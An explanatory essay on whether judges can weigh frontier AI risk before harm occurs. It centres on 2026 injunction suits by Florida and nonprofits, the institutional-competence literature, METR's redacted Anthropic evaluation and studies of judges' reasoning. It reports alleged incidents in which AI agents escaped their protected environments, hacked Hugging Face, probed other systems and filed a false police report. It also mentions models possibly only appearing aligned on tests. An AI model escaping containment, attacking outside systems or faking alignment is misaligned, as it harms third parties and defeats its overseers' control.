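# Can judges assess the dangers of frontier AI before harm occurs?

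## What a judge is asked to decide before any harm has happened

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them. In the autumn of 2026, the state of Florida and a group of nonprofits each asked an American court to make some of those companies stop. Both sets of plaintiffs point to harm that has already occurred, but the disaster they fear most has not. A court that grants or refuses such a request makes an ex ante judgment, a decision about a danger before the harm happens. A generalist judge makes that decision, meaning one who hears all kinds of cases and isn't required to have training in the science at issue. Whether such judges can do this well is an old dispute in American law, partly over who else could do it, and the usual alternative is an expert agency.

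### The two requests

Florida's case began as a consumer suit on 1 June 2026, when the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in the circuit court for Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state wants damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Much of the suit concerns children, and users who turned to the chatbot before hurting themselves or others.

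The parties then spent the summer arguing over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court because the complaint refers to a federal law on children's online privacy (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The federal judge found that the court lacked jurisdiction and returned the case to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

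On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a much broader order, a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety mechanisms. The state also wants OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT, stop giving it human attributes, stop it from soliciting engagement and stop advertising it as safe (Rohrer, 2026, *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development*). Florida bases its request for the broadest order on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets a state act against conduct that harms the public at large. Its lawyers call OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man" (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*).

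The state's evidence consists largely of insiders' warnings and incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (Stan, 2026) mentions a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. One insider, Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation that same month, warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The state also cites an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees who support enforced slowdowns if they prove necessary. On this basis, its lawyers write that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

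OpenAI does not accept that reading. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told Walker and Lotz that the company wants to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company" (*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). In mid-November, Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), still listed the case as "under deliberation" and showed no step after the September motion.

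The second request came on 12 November, when four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they object to include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, and the development of superintelligence. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems.

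The California nonprofits want a broader order than Florida does. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), it would bar the five developers from building or deploying more capable systems at all, and bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face breach of July. The plaintiffs say that hundreds of agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. The complaint then describes smaller episodes at several companies, such as an attempt on the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes company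 leaders. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Bot Mutiny reported that, as of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

### What the court does with such a request

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a defendant who disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court. A preliminary injunction, which Florida calls temporary, applies only while the case is pending. Judges grant these orders sparingly. In Vermont, a man asked a court to block software updates because he feared losing contact with what he took to be "autonomous presences". The judge repeated the standard warning that an injunction is an extraordinary remedy, for cases where the right to it is clear. Plaintiffs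 must also show that they are entitled to sue (standing) and, usually, that the harm would be irreparable. Under a doctrine of abstention, a California judge may also decline to decide if another branch of government is better placed to do so. A plaintiff can fail on any of these points before the court considers the science.

If the case gets that far, one judge finds the facts that bear on the injunction. A jury may later hear Florida's claims for damages, but it would not decide the temporary order. The nonprofits ask only for an injunction, so their case would most likely end in a bench trial, in which the judge alone finds the facts.

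The judge learns the science mainly from experts whom the parties choose and pay. Each expert sets out an opinion in a report or a sworn statement, which the other side can ask the judge to exclude as unreliable. Lawyers have already fought over testimony about AI's dangers in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. If the judge admits the opinion, the expert testifies, and the opposing lawyer then cross-examines them, looking for gaps, concessions and bias. The judge then decides whom to believe. In civil cases, a fact usually counts as proved if it is more likely true than not. When a plaintiff seeks a preliminary order, all of this happens quickly, often on written statements alone.

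Cross-examination is good at exposing a witness who has misread a document or ignored a test result, but less good at showing the judge what experts in the field generally think. Each party can keep looking until it finds an expert who helps its case, so the two who testify may disagree much more than most of their colleagues do.

### A forecast is not an accident report

Most expert evidence in American courts concerns things that have already happened. If a crane has collapsed, investigators can examine the broken metal, read the maintenance log and test an identical part. The experts may still disagree about the cause, but they are considering a single event that left traces, and "more likely than not" is a natural standard for settling the dispute.

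When a judge has to assess a harm that hasn't happened, the dispute is about a probability. A plaintiff who alleges a 3% chance of catastrophe is trying to prove that the chance is about 3%, not that catastrophe is more likely than not (though the law of irreparable harm may demand more). The judge has no damage to examine as evidence and does not find out afterwards who was right. If the court refuses to halt development and five years pass without a catastrophe, the expert who said 10% and the expert who said 0.01% can both say that the outcome fits their estimate. If the court orders a halt and no catastrophe follows, nobody can tell whether the order prevented one.

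The incidents in the two AI cases raise questions about both the past and the future. Server logs can largely show what the agents did at Hugging Face, but judging what that implies about a far worse event requires a forecast. Walker and Lotz report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and that most of those examined so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. Florida's lawyers treat such episodes as near misses, writing that it is "only by the grace of the Almighty" that no OpenAI agent has yet compromised a water supply or shut down a power grid. A defense expert could take the same record as a sign that failures are frequent, small and recoverable. To decide which of them is right, a judge would need to know not only the number of incidents but also how many agent runs produced them, how severity varies among them, and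 whether severity rises as models improve.

### Four questions of fact

Legal tests aside, the judge has to decide what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be, and whether the order would reduce the danger. The filings help much more with some of these questions than with others.

The nonprofit plaintiffs name several quite different dangers: AI-driven cyberattacks, bioweapons and a runaway process in which AI improves itself beyond human control. The agent incidents are decent evidence about cyberattacks and about the general difficulty of keeping agents within bounds, but they provide almost no evidence about bioweapons. A judge who accepts "AI is dangerous" as a single fact would count evidence for one danger toward another.

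The record is weakest on likelihood. Amodei's 25% is the most specific number in the nonprofits' opening pages, but it is hard to use because "really, really badly" is not a defined event, there is no time limit, and the figure covers the future of AI in general, not what these five companies will do if no court intervenes. Christiano's warning gives a time frame but no probability. Statements like these help a plaintiff because evidence rules generally allow a party's own words to be used against it, and because a company would find it awkward to call its chief executive an alarmist. But they are remarks from interviews and essays, so an expert would have to turn them into an estimate for a stated event over a stated period, and the other side's expert would attack every step.

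As evidence of severity, the nonprofits cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Companies write such filings partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so they tend to list every serious possibility. The warning is therefore fair evidence of how bad an incident could be, but poor evidence of how probable it is. A harder problem is that likelihood varies with severity. A costly cyberattack is far more likely than extinction, so a judge who combines the probability of a cyberattack with the magnitude of extinction will get a frightening but meaningless estimate of the danger.

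Whether the order would work gets the least attention. Florida's order would bind OpenAI but leave Anthropic and Google free to continue, and the San Francisco order would bind five American developers and none in China. A halt might give safety researchers more time, or it might let less careful developers take the lead, and the judge would need evidence about both possibilities. Florida's order would also permit development with "third-party approved safety guardrails", so the court would have to find that such guardrails exist and are effective, but the nonprofits in San Francisco allege that there is no reliable method of controlling these systems.

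The effect of an injunction depends on what the company would do without one, and that changes too. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when Florida filed its motion. It resumed on 1 October, and it reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now runs frontier training without live internet access. Its practices may have changed again by the time of a hearing.

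### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how the four answers combine. Suppose a halt to development would cost $50 billion, the feared harm would cost $10 trillion, and the halt would prevent half of that harm. If *p* is the probability that the harm occurs without a halt, the expected benefit of the halt is *p* × 0.5 × $10 trillion, or *p* × $5 trillion. This exceeds the $50 billion cost only if *p* is above 1%.

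Now suppose that the experts' estimates of *p* run from 0.01% to 10%.

| Probability the judge accepts | Expected harm prevented | Cost of the halt | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.5 billion | $50 billion | $49.5 billion loss |
| 1% | $50 billion | $50 billion | Break-even |
| 10% | $500 billion | $50 billion | $450 billion gain |

At the low estimate, the halt is worth only a small fraction of what it costs, and at the high estimate it is worth ten times what it costs. Only the estimate differs in this example, so the case depends on whose estimate the judge accepts.

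The break-even probability also depends on the other inputs. If rivals abroad carried on and the halt prevented only 5% of the harm, it would rise from 1% to 10%, and even the most worried expert would only just support a halt. If the harm were $100 trillion and half of it were preventable, it would fall to 0.1%. Some people would refuse to put any price on human extinction. For them, almost any probability above zero would justify a halt, and the argument would shift to whether the danger is real. No statute requires a judge to decide by this arithmetic, but a judge who weighs the hardship of an order against the danger it would avert is making a rough version of the same comparison, even without numbers.

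Averaging the experts' estimates does not help much, because the result depends on which average the judge uses. The ordinary average of 0.01% and 10% is about 5%, which favors the halt. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer when estimates differ by factors of ten or more, is about 0.3%, which counts against the halt.

Judges usually decide which witness to believe, and that habit can also lead to the wrong decision. A judge might find the low estimate much more convincing and give the worried expert only a one-in-five chance of being right. Under the "more likely than not" standard, the worried expert loses and the judge refuses the halt. But a one-in-five chance that the risk is 10% and a four-in-five chance that it is 0.01% give an overall probability of about 2%, twice the break-even point. On these invented numbers, the halt is worth ordering once the judge gives the worried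 expert about a one-in-ten chance of being right.

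## The case that courts are the wrong body to judge technological risk, and the replies

Many legal scholars think judges shouldn't weigh such forecasts. They object more to how lawsuits work than to judges' ability. Even a brilliant judge hears only what the parties bring, when they choose to bring it, and answers only the questions they ask. Lawyers call this an issue of institutional competence, meaning how well a body's design suits it to decide a given kind of question. The critics mostly want an expert agency to decide instead. Others reply that agencies have design faults too.

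### Fuller's spider web

The best-known version of the objection comes from Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard. Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, starts from the premise that people take part in a lawsuit by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments to someone who must base a decision on them. He thinks a court is the wrong place for any task that makes this kind of participation meaningless.

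Fuller calls the tasks that fail this test "polycentric", or many-centered. In one of his examples, a woman left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without specifying which museum should get which. Whether a museum wants the Cézanne depends on whether it is getting the Renoir, so neither side can usefully argue about any single painting. Fuller compares such problems to a spider web, where pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others. Pulling twice as hard doesn't simply double each change, because a weak strand may snap.

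A court that set wages and prices would meet the same difficulty on a national scale. A higher price for aluminum would change the demand for many kinds of steel and plastic, and an increase of four cents a pound might affect different people than an increase of three. The court couldn't hear everyone affected, and it wouldn't know whom to invite until it had chosen a price.

An order to halt frontier AI has much of this character. A six-month pause, a cap on computing power and a ban on automated research would each push work, customers and money to different places. The judge's choice among them would affect chip makers, cloud providers, hospitals and foreign developers, almost none of whom are before the court. OpenAI comes close to Fuller's point when it complains that policy should cover the whole industry. But other parts of the AI suits are ordinary two-sided disputes, such as those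 over what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face or whether the company misled its customers about safety.

Fuller also accepted that polycentricity is a matter of degree and that nearly every lawsuit contains some. Suppose a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If that crossing is like all the others, the ruling implies that the whole line needs underpasses, and building them might kill more people, for example in blasting accidents, than they save. Fuller thought courts could handle some of these problems by revising their precedents as later cases revealed the side effects. Revising precedents helps much less with a danger that may be irreversible, because there might be no later case in which to correct the mistake.

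Fuller's argument doesn't automatically favor agencies. The only methods he thought suitable for strongly polycentric problems were contract and "managerial direction", in which someone with authority runs the activity. An agency that decides by holding hearings and weighing submissions has the same difficulty with these problems as a judge.

### Judges who manage and judges who decide

Fuller circulated the first version of the article in 1957. By the time it was published two decades later, American judges were doing much of what he had warned against. Abram Chayes, another Harvard law professor, described and defended the change in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976).

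Chayes wrote that in the traditional lawsuit, two parties argue about a past event, and the winner gets a remedy that matches the wrong. The newer suits over segregated schools, prisons and employment practices involved many groups, and much of the evidence concerned how an institution would behave in the future. The remedy was often a long order that the parties negotiated and the judge supervised for years. Chayes thought judges had strengths in this role. They don't depend on political favor, they have to respond to the grievances people bring them, and they can tailor an order to one situation. They can also call on outside help without building a bureaucracy.

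Donald Horowitz was much more critical of the same development in *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977). He argued that courts frame problems as questions of rights, which draws attention away from costs and alternatives. They deal with policy piecemeal and only when someone sues, and that person may be quite unlike the others the ruling will affect. Trial procedure is well suited to establishing "historical facts", meaning what happened between the parties, but poorly suited to establishing "social facts", meaning how people and organizations generally behave. After a case ends, a court has no routine way to find out whether its policy worked. Horowitz traced the effects of four rulings, including an order to equalize spending among Washington's public schools, and found consequences that the judges had not expected.

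Much of this list applies to the AI suits. Whether larger models are harder to control and whether rivals would fill the gap left by a halt are both questions of social fact. Neither judge would have the whole industry in court. But Chayes's argument is stronger on follow-up. After a judge issues an injunction, either side can return with new evidence and ask the judge to change or end it. An injunction against an AI developer would probably need such revisions every few months.

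Chayes's examples give the AI plaintiffs limited support. In the school and prison cases, a judge had normally found that officials had already broken the law, and the predictions concerned how to correct the violation. In the AI suits, the judge would have to predict both the harm and the effect of the remedy.

### The new risk in court and the old risk outside it

In *Safety and the Second Best* (1985), Peter Huber, who had a law degree and a doctorate in mechanical engineering, argued more specifically that courts make life more dangerous by being too hard on new technology. He was writing about "public risks", which are hazards that producers create centrally or in bulk, that spread widely, and that the people exposed can neither understand nor control very well. Vaccines and nuclear plants carry public risks, while the risk from a wood stove is private.

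Gillette and Krier (1990), in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, set out Huber's reasoning before attacking it. Huber held that new technologies are generally safer than the ones they replace, and that public risks are generally smaller than private ones. But courts hear only from the new technology's victims. The people it saved have no injury to sue over and usually don't know they were saved. If a hypothetical vaccine kills ten people a year and prevents a thousand deaths, the ten families may sue, but the thousand survivors won't. Judges and juries therefore impose costs on the new product that the old hazard never had to bear. The new product becomes more expensive or disappears, people return to the older, riskier one, and total harm rises.

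Olson's think-tank brief *Comparative Risk* (1987) gives some of the standard examples. If safety rules make flying too expensive, more vacationers will drive, and if protesters block nuclear power, there will be more underground coal mining. Huber also doubted that courts could tell good science from bad, complaining in a paper for a 1985 engineering symposium that they often failed to recognize where science ends and "other bodies of learning or ignorance begin".

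One reply is that the defendant can speak for the people its product saves. Huber anticipated this and answered that a company will claim such benefits whether or not they exist. Gillette and Krier agree, but they distinguish claiming a benefit from giving reliable evidence of it. A defendant facing a large judgment has a strong reason to produce that evidence, and the AI companies could afford to. Huber's own earlier work also weakens the case for giving the decision to an agency. In *Exorcists versus Gatekeepers* (1983), he described a federal regulatory system with the same bias, screening new hazards strictly and treating old ones more gently.

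It's also unclear how far the argument applies to AI. The rule of thumb that newer is safer comes from products with accident records, such as aircraft and power stations. More capable AI has no such record, and a technology that might cause human extinction isn't replacing an older one that carried a similar risk. Still, the judge ought to make Huber's comparison. The order the nonprofits seek targets more capable systems, not the models already in use, so the benefits at stake come from preventing harms that only better models could prevent, for instance by speeding up the search for a treatment. Those benefits could be large, but counting everything AI already does would exaggerate them.

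### Who gets into court at all

In 1966, two decades before Huber, the law professor N. William Hines argued that courts were bad at controlling water pollution. Like Huber, he complained that judges couldn't absorb the technical evidence, couldn't plan ahead and heard only from whoever happened to sue. But he concluded that courts restrained polluters too little, whereas Huber thought they restrained new technology too much. Gillette and Krier use this comparison to show that one can't tell from a list of judicial weaknesses whether courts will restrain technology too much or too little.

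Gillette and Krier separate two kinds of bias. "Process bias" affects how a claim fares in court, and "access bias" affects whether it gets there. Huber wrote almost entirely about process bias. Gillette and Krier argue that even if he was right that juries sympathize with victims, access bias works strongly against victims. Public risks often take years to show their effects, so the evidence fades and the deadline for suing may pass. If the harm is small for each victim, nobody has enough at stake to pay for a lawsuit, even when the total harm is enormous. Victims live far apart and may not know who caused their injury. Each is also tempted to wait for someone else to sue, since a court order to stop a hazard protects everybody. Plaintiffs who sued before any injury were in an even weaker position, because most states at the time did not recognize a claim for merely being at risk.

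The two biases might roughly cancel out, but Gillette and Krier don't prove this, and they present their account as a model of litigation rather than a measurement. They also cite court decisions that favored defendants, including several on the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, as a reason to doubt that process bias consistently helps victims.

The suits against AI companies fit the pattern. A catastrophe would threaten nearly everyone, but the plaintiffs are a state official and four nonprofits, who don't need a personal payout to make a lawsuit worthwhile. California's Unfair Competition Law also requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, so the nonprofits must show a loss of their own before a court will hear their claims about a future catastrophe.

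Huber assumed that agencies, which don't need to wait for a plaintiff, solve the problem of everybody waiting for someone else to act. Gillette and Krier call that assumption "very questionable". They also object to the idea that experts see risk more accurately than the public does. Experts tend to count expected deaths and illnesses, while other people also care about things like whether anyone chose to run the risk. Gillette and Krier conclude only that the advocates of wholesale deference to agencies haven't made their case, not that the existing division of labor is the best available.

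### Liability after harm, regulation before it

Gillette and Krier make one concession to agencies, for cases where the company at fault couldn't pay for all the harm it caused. They take this point from the economist Steven Shavell, whose *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares two ways of making a company careful. Liability lets the company choose its precautions and makes it pay if they fail, while regulation tells it in advance what to do. In Shavell's model, which works better depends on four factors.

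| What matters | Which way it points | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk and the cost of reducing it | Toward liability, if the company knows more than the regulator | Developers know much more about their own systems |
| Whether the company could pay for the harm | Toward regulation, if it couldn't | No developer could pay for a multi-trillion-dollar disaster |
| Whether the company might escape a lawsuit | Toward regulation, if victims are scattered or the cause is hard to trace | Investigators may struggle to trace an attack to one model, and nobody sues after extinction |
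| What each system costs to run | Usually toward liability, since most of its costs arise only after harm | Continuous inspection of fast-changing systems would be expensive |

Liability deters a company less when the harm it might cause exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $50 billion to cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. For society, the precaution is worth 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, so the company ought to take it. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it has, so the precaution saves it only 1% of that, or $10 billion, in expected damages. A company that thinks only of its own money will decline.

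In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil suggested a way to make liability work for AI catastrophes. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophic risk. The company would then pay for that risk while it still had the money. This works only if smaller, similar incidents come before the disaster, and courts would have to quantify the same unrealized risk that makes injunction suits so difficult.

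An injunction suit has features of both liability and regulation, the two approaches Shavell compares. Private parties can bring it, as with liability, but it acts before harm occurs, as regulation does. (Florida's suit has a public plaintiff but still leaves the decision to a judge.) Acting early avoids the problem of companies that can't pay for the harm or that escape suit. But an injunction gives up the main advantage of liability, which is that the company uses its own superior knowledge to choose precautions. A judge who orders a halt has to choose for the company, usually knowing less than the company or a competent regulator would. The halt also causes losses immediately, whether or not the danger is real.

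Shavell's model therefore gives good reasons to control catastrophic AI risk in advance. But it doesn't establish that a judge should do so, and the knowledge factor counts against choosing a judge.

### Comparing real institutions

Neil Komesar, a legal scholar at the University of Wisconsin, thought that most arguments about institutional competence were incomplete. In *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994), he pointed out that showing how badly courts do a job proves little without showing that another available body would do it better. Courts tend to get worse at handling a problem as it becomes more complex and affects more people, but so do legislatures, agencies and markets.

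Komesar mainly asks who has the resources to take part in a decision. In politics, a few people with a lot at stake often beat many people who each have little at stake, because the few will pay for lobbyists and the many won't follow the issue. In frontier AI, a handful of developers have enormous stakes and the public is dispersed. The developers could send engineers and lawyers to an agency every week. They can also outspend the plaintiffs in a lawsuit, but they can't stop one determined plaintiff from being heard, and the judge has to give reasons for the result.

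If neither a court nor an agency acts, the companies decide how much risk to take. Gillette and Krier explain why that can go wrong even when managers understand the danger. They imagine a manager who can either earn an almost certain $1 million in profit or remove a 1% chance of a $100 million loss. The two options are worth about the same on average, but the manager will tend to take the profit because it is easier to show her superiors than an accident that didn't happen.

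Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) compares legislatures, agencies and courts as regulators of AI. Scherer argued that legislatures have democratic legitimacy but little technical expertise, while agencies can hire specialists and act before harm occurs. Courts are good at working out who was responsible for an injury, but they react to events and see only the disputes that people bring them. Scherer proposed a federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Developers of certified systems would face limited liability, while those who sold uncertified ones would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful.

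Under Scherer's plan, courts would decide claims for compensation and the agency would set safety standards. Florida and the nonprofits want judges to take on part of the agency's work. They are also asking for more than the agency could have done, since it would have had no power to ban uncertified systems. Congress never created the agency, so a judge today can't leave the matter to it. Komesar's question therefore has to be about the agencies and laws that exist.

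Practicing lawyers have been wary of such suits. In September 2026, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* considered whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster, and its headline summarized the attorneys' answer as "Not So Fast".

An agency's experts may not know the answer either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "to put it generously, nascent". Cotra writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught a model to do well on the alignment tests. The usual case for agencies assumes that they can hire experts who have knowledge judges lack. An agency could hire people who understand AI systems far better than a judge does, but they would still rely heavily on personal judgment.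 An agency's advantage is likely to be greatest on technical questions with known methods, such as whether a company's containment works as described, and smaller on the probability of catastrophe.

### Can a court get evidence that others can't?

One claimed advantage of courts is that they can force companies to disclose what they know about a danger, which doesn't require the judge to be good at science. In the stage of a lawsuit called discovery, a plaintiff can demand the defendant's internal documents and question its staff under oath, and the court can punish a refusal. Companies do hide dangers, and Gillette and Krier cite a finding that asbestos manufacturers had information about the risk to workers and "aggressively concealed it". Wendy Wagner argued in *When All Else Fails* (2007) that lawsuits can bring out information about dangerous products when regulators fail to get it.

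A recent dispute over evidence from Anthropic gives some idea of how useful this power might be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company in the late summer and autumn of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, without payment from the company. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though they wouldn't have been surprised if theaccurate figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

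Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the general policy, under which outsiders get deep access and publish their conclusions, while information that is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors stays private.

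METR did have some protection. It could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An earlier METR review had weaker formal terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole publication, although it made no redactions.

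A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote for the company on 4 December that the material was too sensitive to hand over, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter under the same title (Byrne, 2026). He argued that material unsuitable for publication could still be shared with a committee that would hold it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December but threatened no penalty.

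An American judge could do what Byrne is asking for and enforce it. Courts routinely handle trade secrets through protective orders, which let lawyers and their experts read a document but forbid them to share it or use it elsewhere. The San Francisco plaintiffs object specifically to AI systems that help build better ones, and Anthropic is a defendant in their case, so METR's withheld evidence would be an obvious request. METR's table would help their lawyers decide what to ask for. Florida has sued only OpenAI, so it would have to seek the same material from Anthropic as a company outside the case, which is usually harder.

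Internal documents can also show where a company's private view differs from its public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the unpublished version gave a central estimate only slightly under two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. Cross-examination works well on this kind of discrepancy. But the same documents might help the defense. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

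Courts' power to compel evidence is limited in practice. A plaintiff normally gets discovery only if the case survives early motions to dismiss, and a judge may rule on a temporary injunction before much discovery has taken place. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, eighteen months of discovery would cover what used to be three years of progress, and the early documents would describe systems the company had long since replaced. Companies might also write less down, or give evaluators less access, if they expected plaintiffs to read the results.

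A protective order would let the judge see evidence about risk but keep it from the public. Cotra wants such evidence to be public because researchers can't develop shared safety standards from judgments whose basis they can't see. A sealed court file would do little to help them develop those standards.

Even with the evidence, a court would still have to interpret it. METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to read it. These were specialists with cooperative witnesses and weeks to ask follow-up questions, whereas a judge would receive the same material through two opposing experts. METR was also estimating how fast the company's research is moving, which is much easier than estimating the chance that the research ends in disaster.

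A legislature can give an agency the power to demand documents and inspect premises, so courts are not the only bodies that can compel disclosure. An agency could use that power continuously, without waiting for a lawsuit to reach discovery, but its officials would have to decide to use it. A private group can sue without persuading those officials to act, though it can compel disclosure only if its case survives until discovery.

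## How well judges reason about science and probability

If a court obtained evidence like METR's, the judge would have to work out what it meant. Psychologists and legal scholars have been testing how well judges reason about science and probability since the 1990s, using surveys, invented cases and short puzzles. Several of their experiments tested skills that a judge in the AI suits would need, such as spotting a weak study or judging a danger in advance, though none concerned AI and most are more than fifteen years old.

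### Telling a sound study from a flawed one

In 1993 the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before admitting it, and many states followed. Under this rule, called the Daubert test after the case, a judge can ask whether an expert's theory is falsifiable, meaning some observation could prove it wrong. The judge can also ask how often the expert's method produces errors, whether other scientists reviewed the work before publication, and whether the field generally accepts it.

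Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, interviewed a representative random sample of 400 state judges. Most said they found the *Daubert* criteria useful. But when asked to explain how they would apply them, only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates. Most understood peer review and general acceptance, the two criteria that let a judge rely on scientists' opinions. The interviews were by telephone, so they may understate what judges can do after reading the briefs in a case. Still, *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) notes that judges use error rates less often than the other criteria when they analyze evidence.

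Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, gave 144 Florida trial judges an invented harassment case in which one side wanted to call a psychologist as an expert. Some judges read about a sound study by the psychologist. Others read about a version that lacked a control group, used an assistant who knew what result the researchers wanted, or had a confound, which is a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the evidence, and neither the soundness of the study nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal made a difference.

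These judges would have excluded most of the good research along with the bad, so they weren't gullible. But those with scientific training rated the sound study higher, and the confounded one lower, than judges without it.

Confounds are easy to miss in AI research too. Suppose an expert testifies that a new model broke out of its test environment more often than an older one. If the new model also had more time and better tools, the result might be weak evidence that newer models are harder to control. Opposing counsel could point this out, but the judge would still have to decide how much it mattered.

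### Using a probability

In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) asked a group of federal magistrate judges, who assist the federal trial courts, how likely it was that carelessness had caused a hypothetical accident. A barrel had fallen from a warehouse hoist and injured a passer-by. Workers secured barrels carelessly only once in 1,000 times. A carelessly secured barrel had a 90% chance of breaking loose, and a properly secured one had a 1% chance.

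The correct answer is 8.3%, though many people answer "about 90%". Out of 100,000 barrels, workers secure 100 carelessly, and 90 of those fall. They secure the other 99,900 properly, and 999 of those fall. So only 90 of the 1,089 barrels that fall were secured carelessly. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range (0–25%), and about 40% chose the highest one (76–100%).

A judge could make the same mistake with an AI safety test, by assuming that if the test flags 90% of dangerous models, a model it flags is 90% likely to be dangerous. That likelihood also depends on how often the test flags safe models and how common dangerous models are. In the barrel problem, the safety inspectors supplied all three numbers. For loss of control over AI, nobody has a reliable figure for how common dangerous models are.

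Guthrie and colleagues think judges usually begin with an intuitive answer, which they sometimes correct by thinking it through. To test this, the researchers gave 252 Florida trial judges three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but 69% of the judges said ten. Those who said ten cents also found the puzzle easier. On average, they guessed that 91% of their colleagues would get it right, while those who answered correctly guessed 65%.

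Irrelevant numbers also influence judges, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In another of the team's experiments, judges set damages for a man who had lost his right arm in a traffic accident. One group learned that his lawyer had demanded $10 million in failed settlement talks, and the other learned only that he wanted a "significant monetary payment". The median award was $1 million in the first group and $700,000 in the second. A low number can reduce awards. When the defendant argued, without basis, that the case was worth less than $75,000, the average award fell by nearly 30%.

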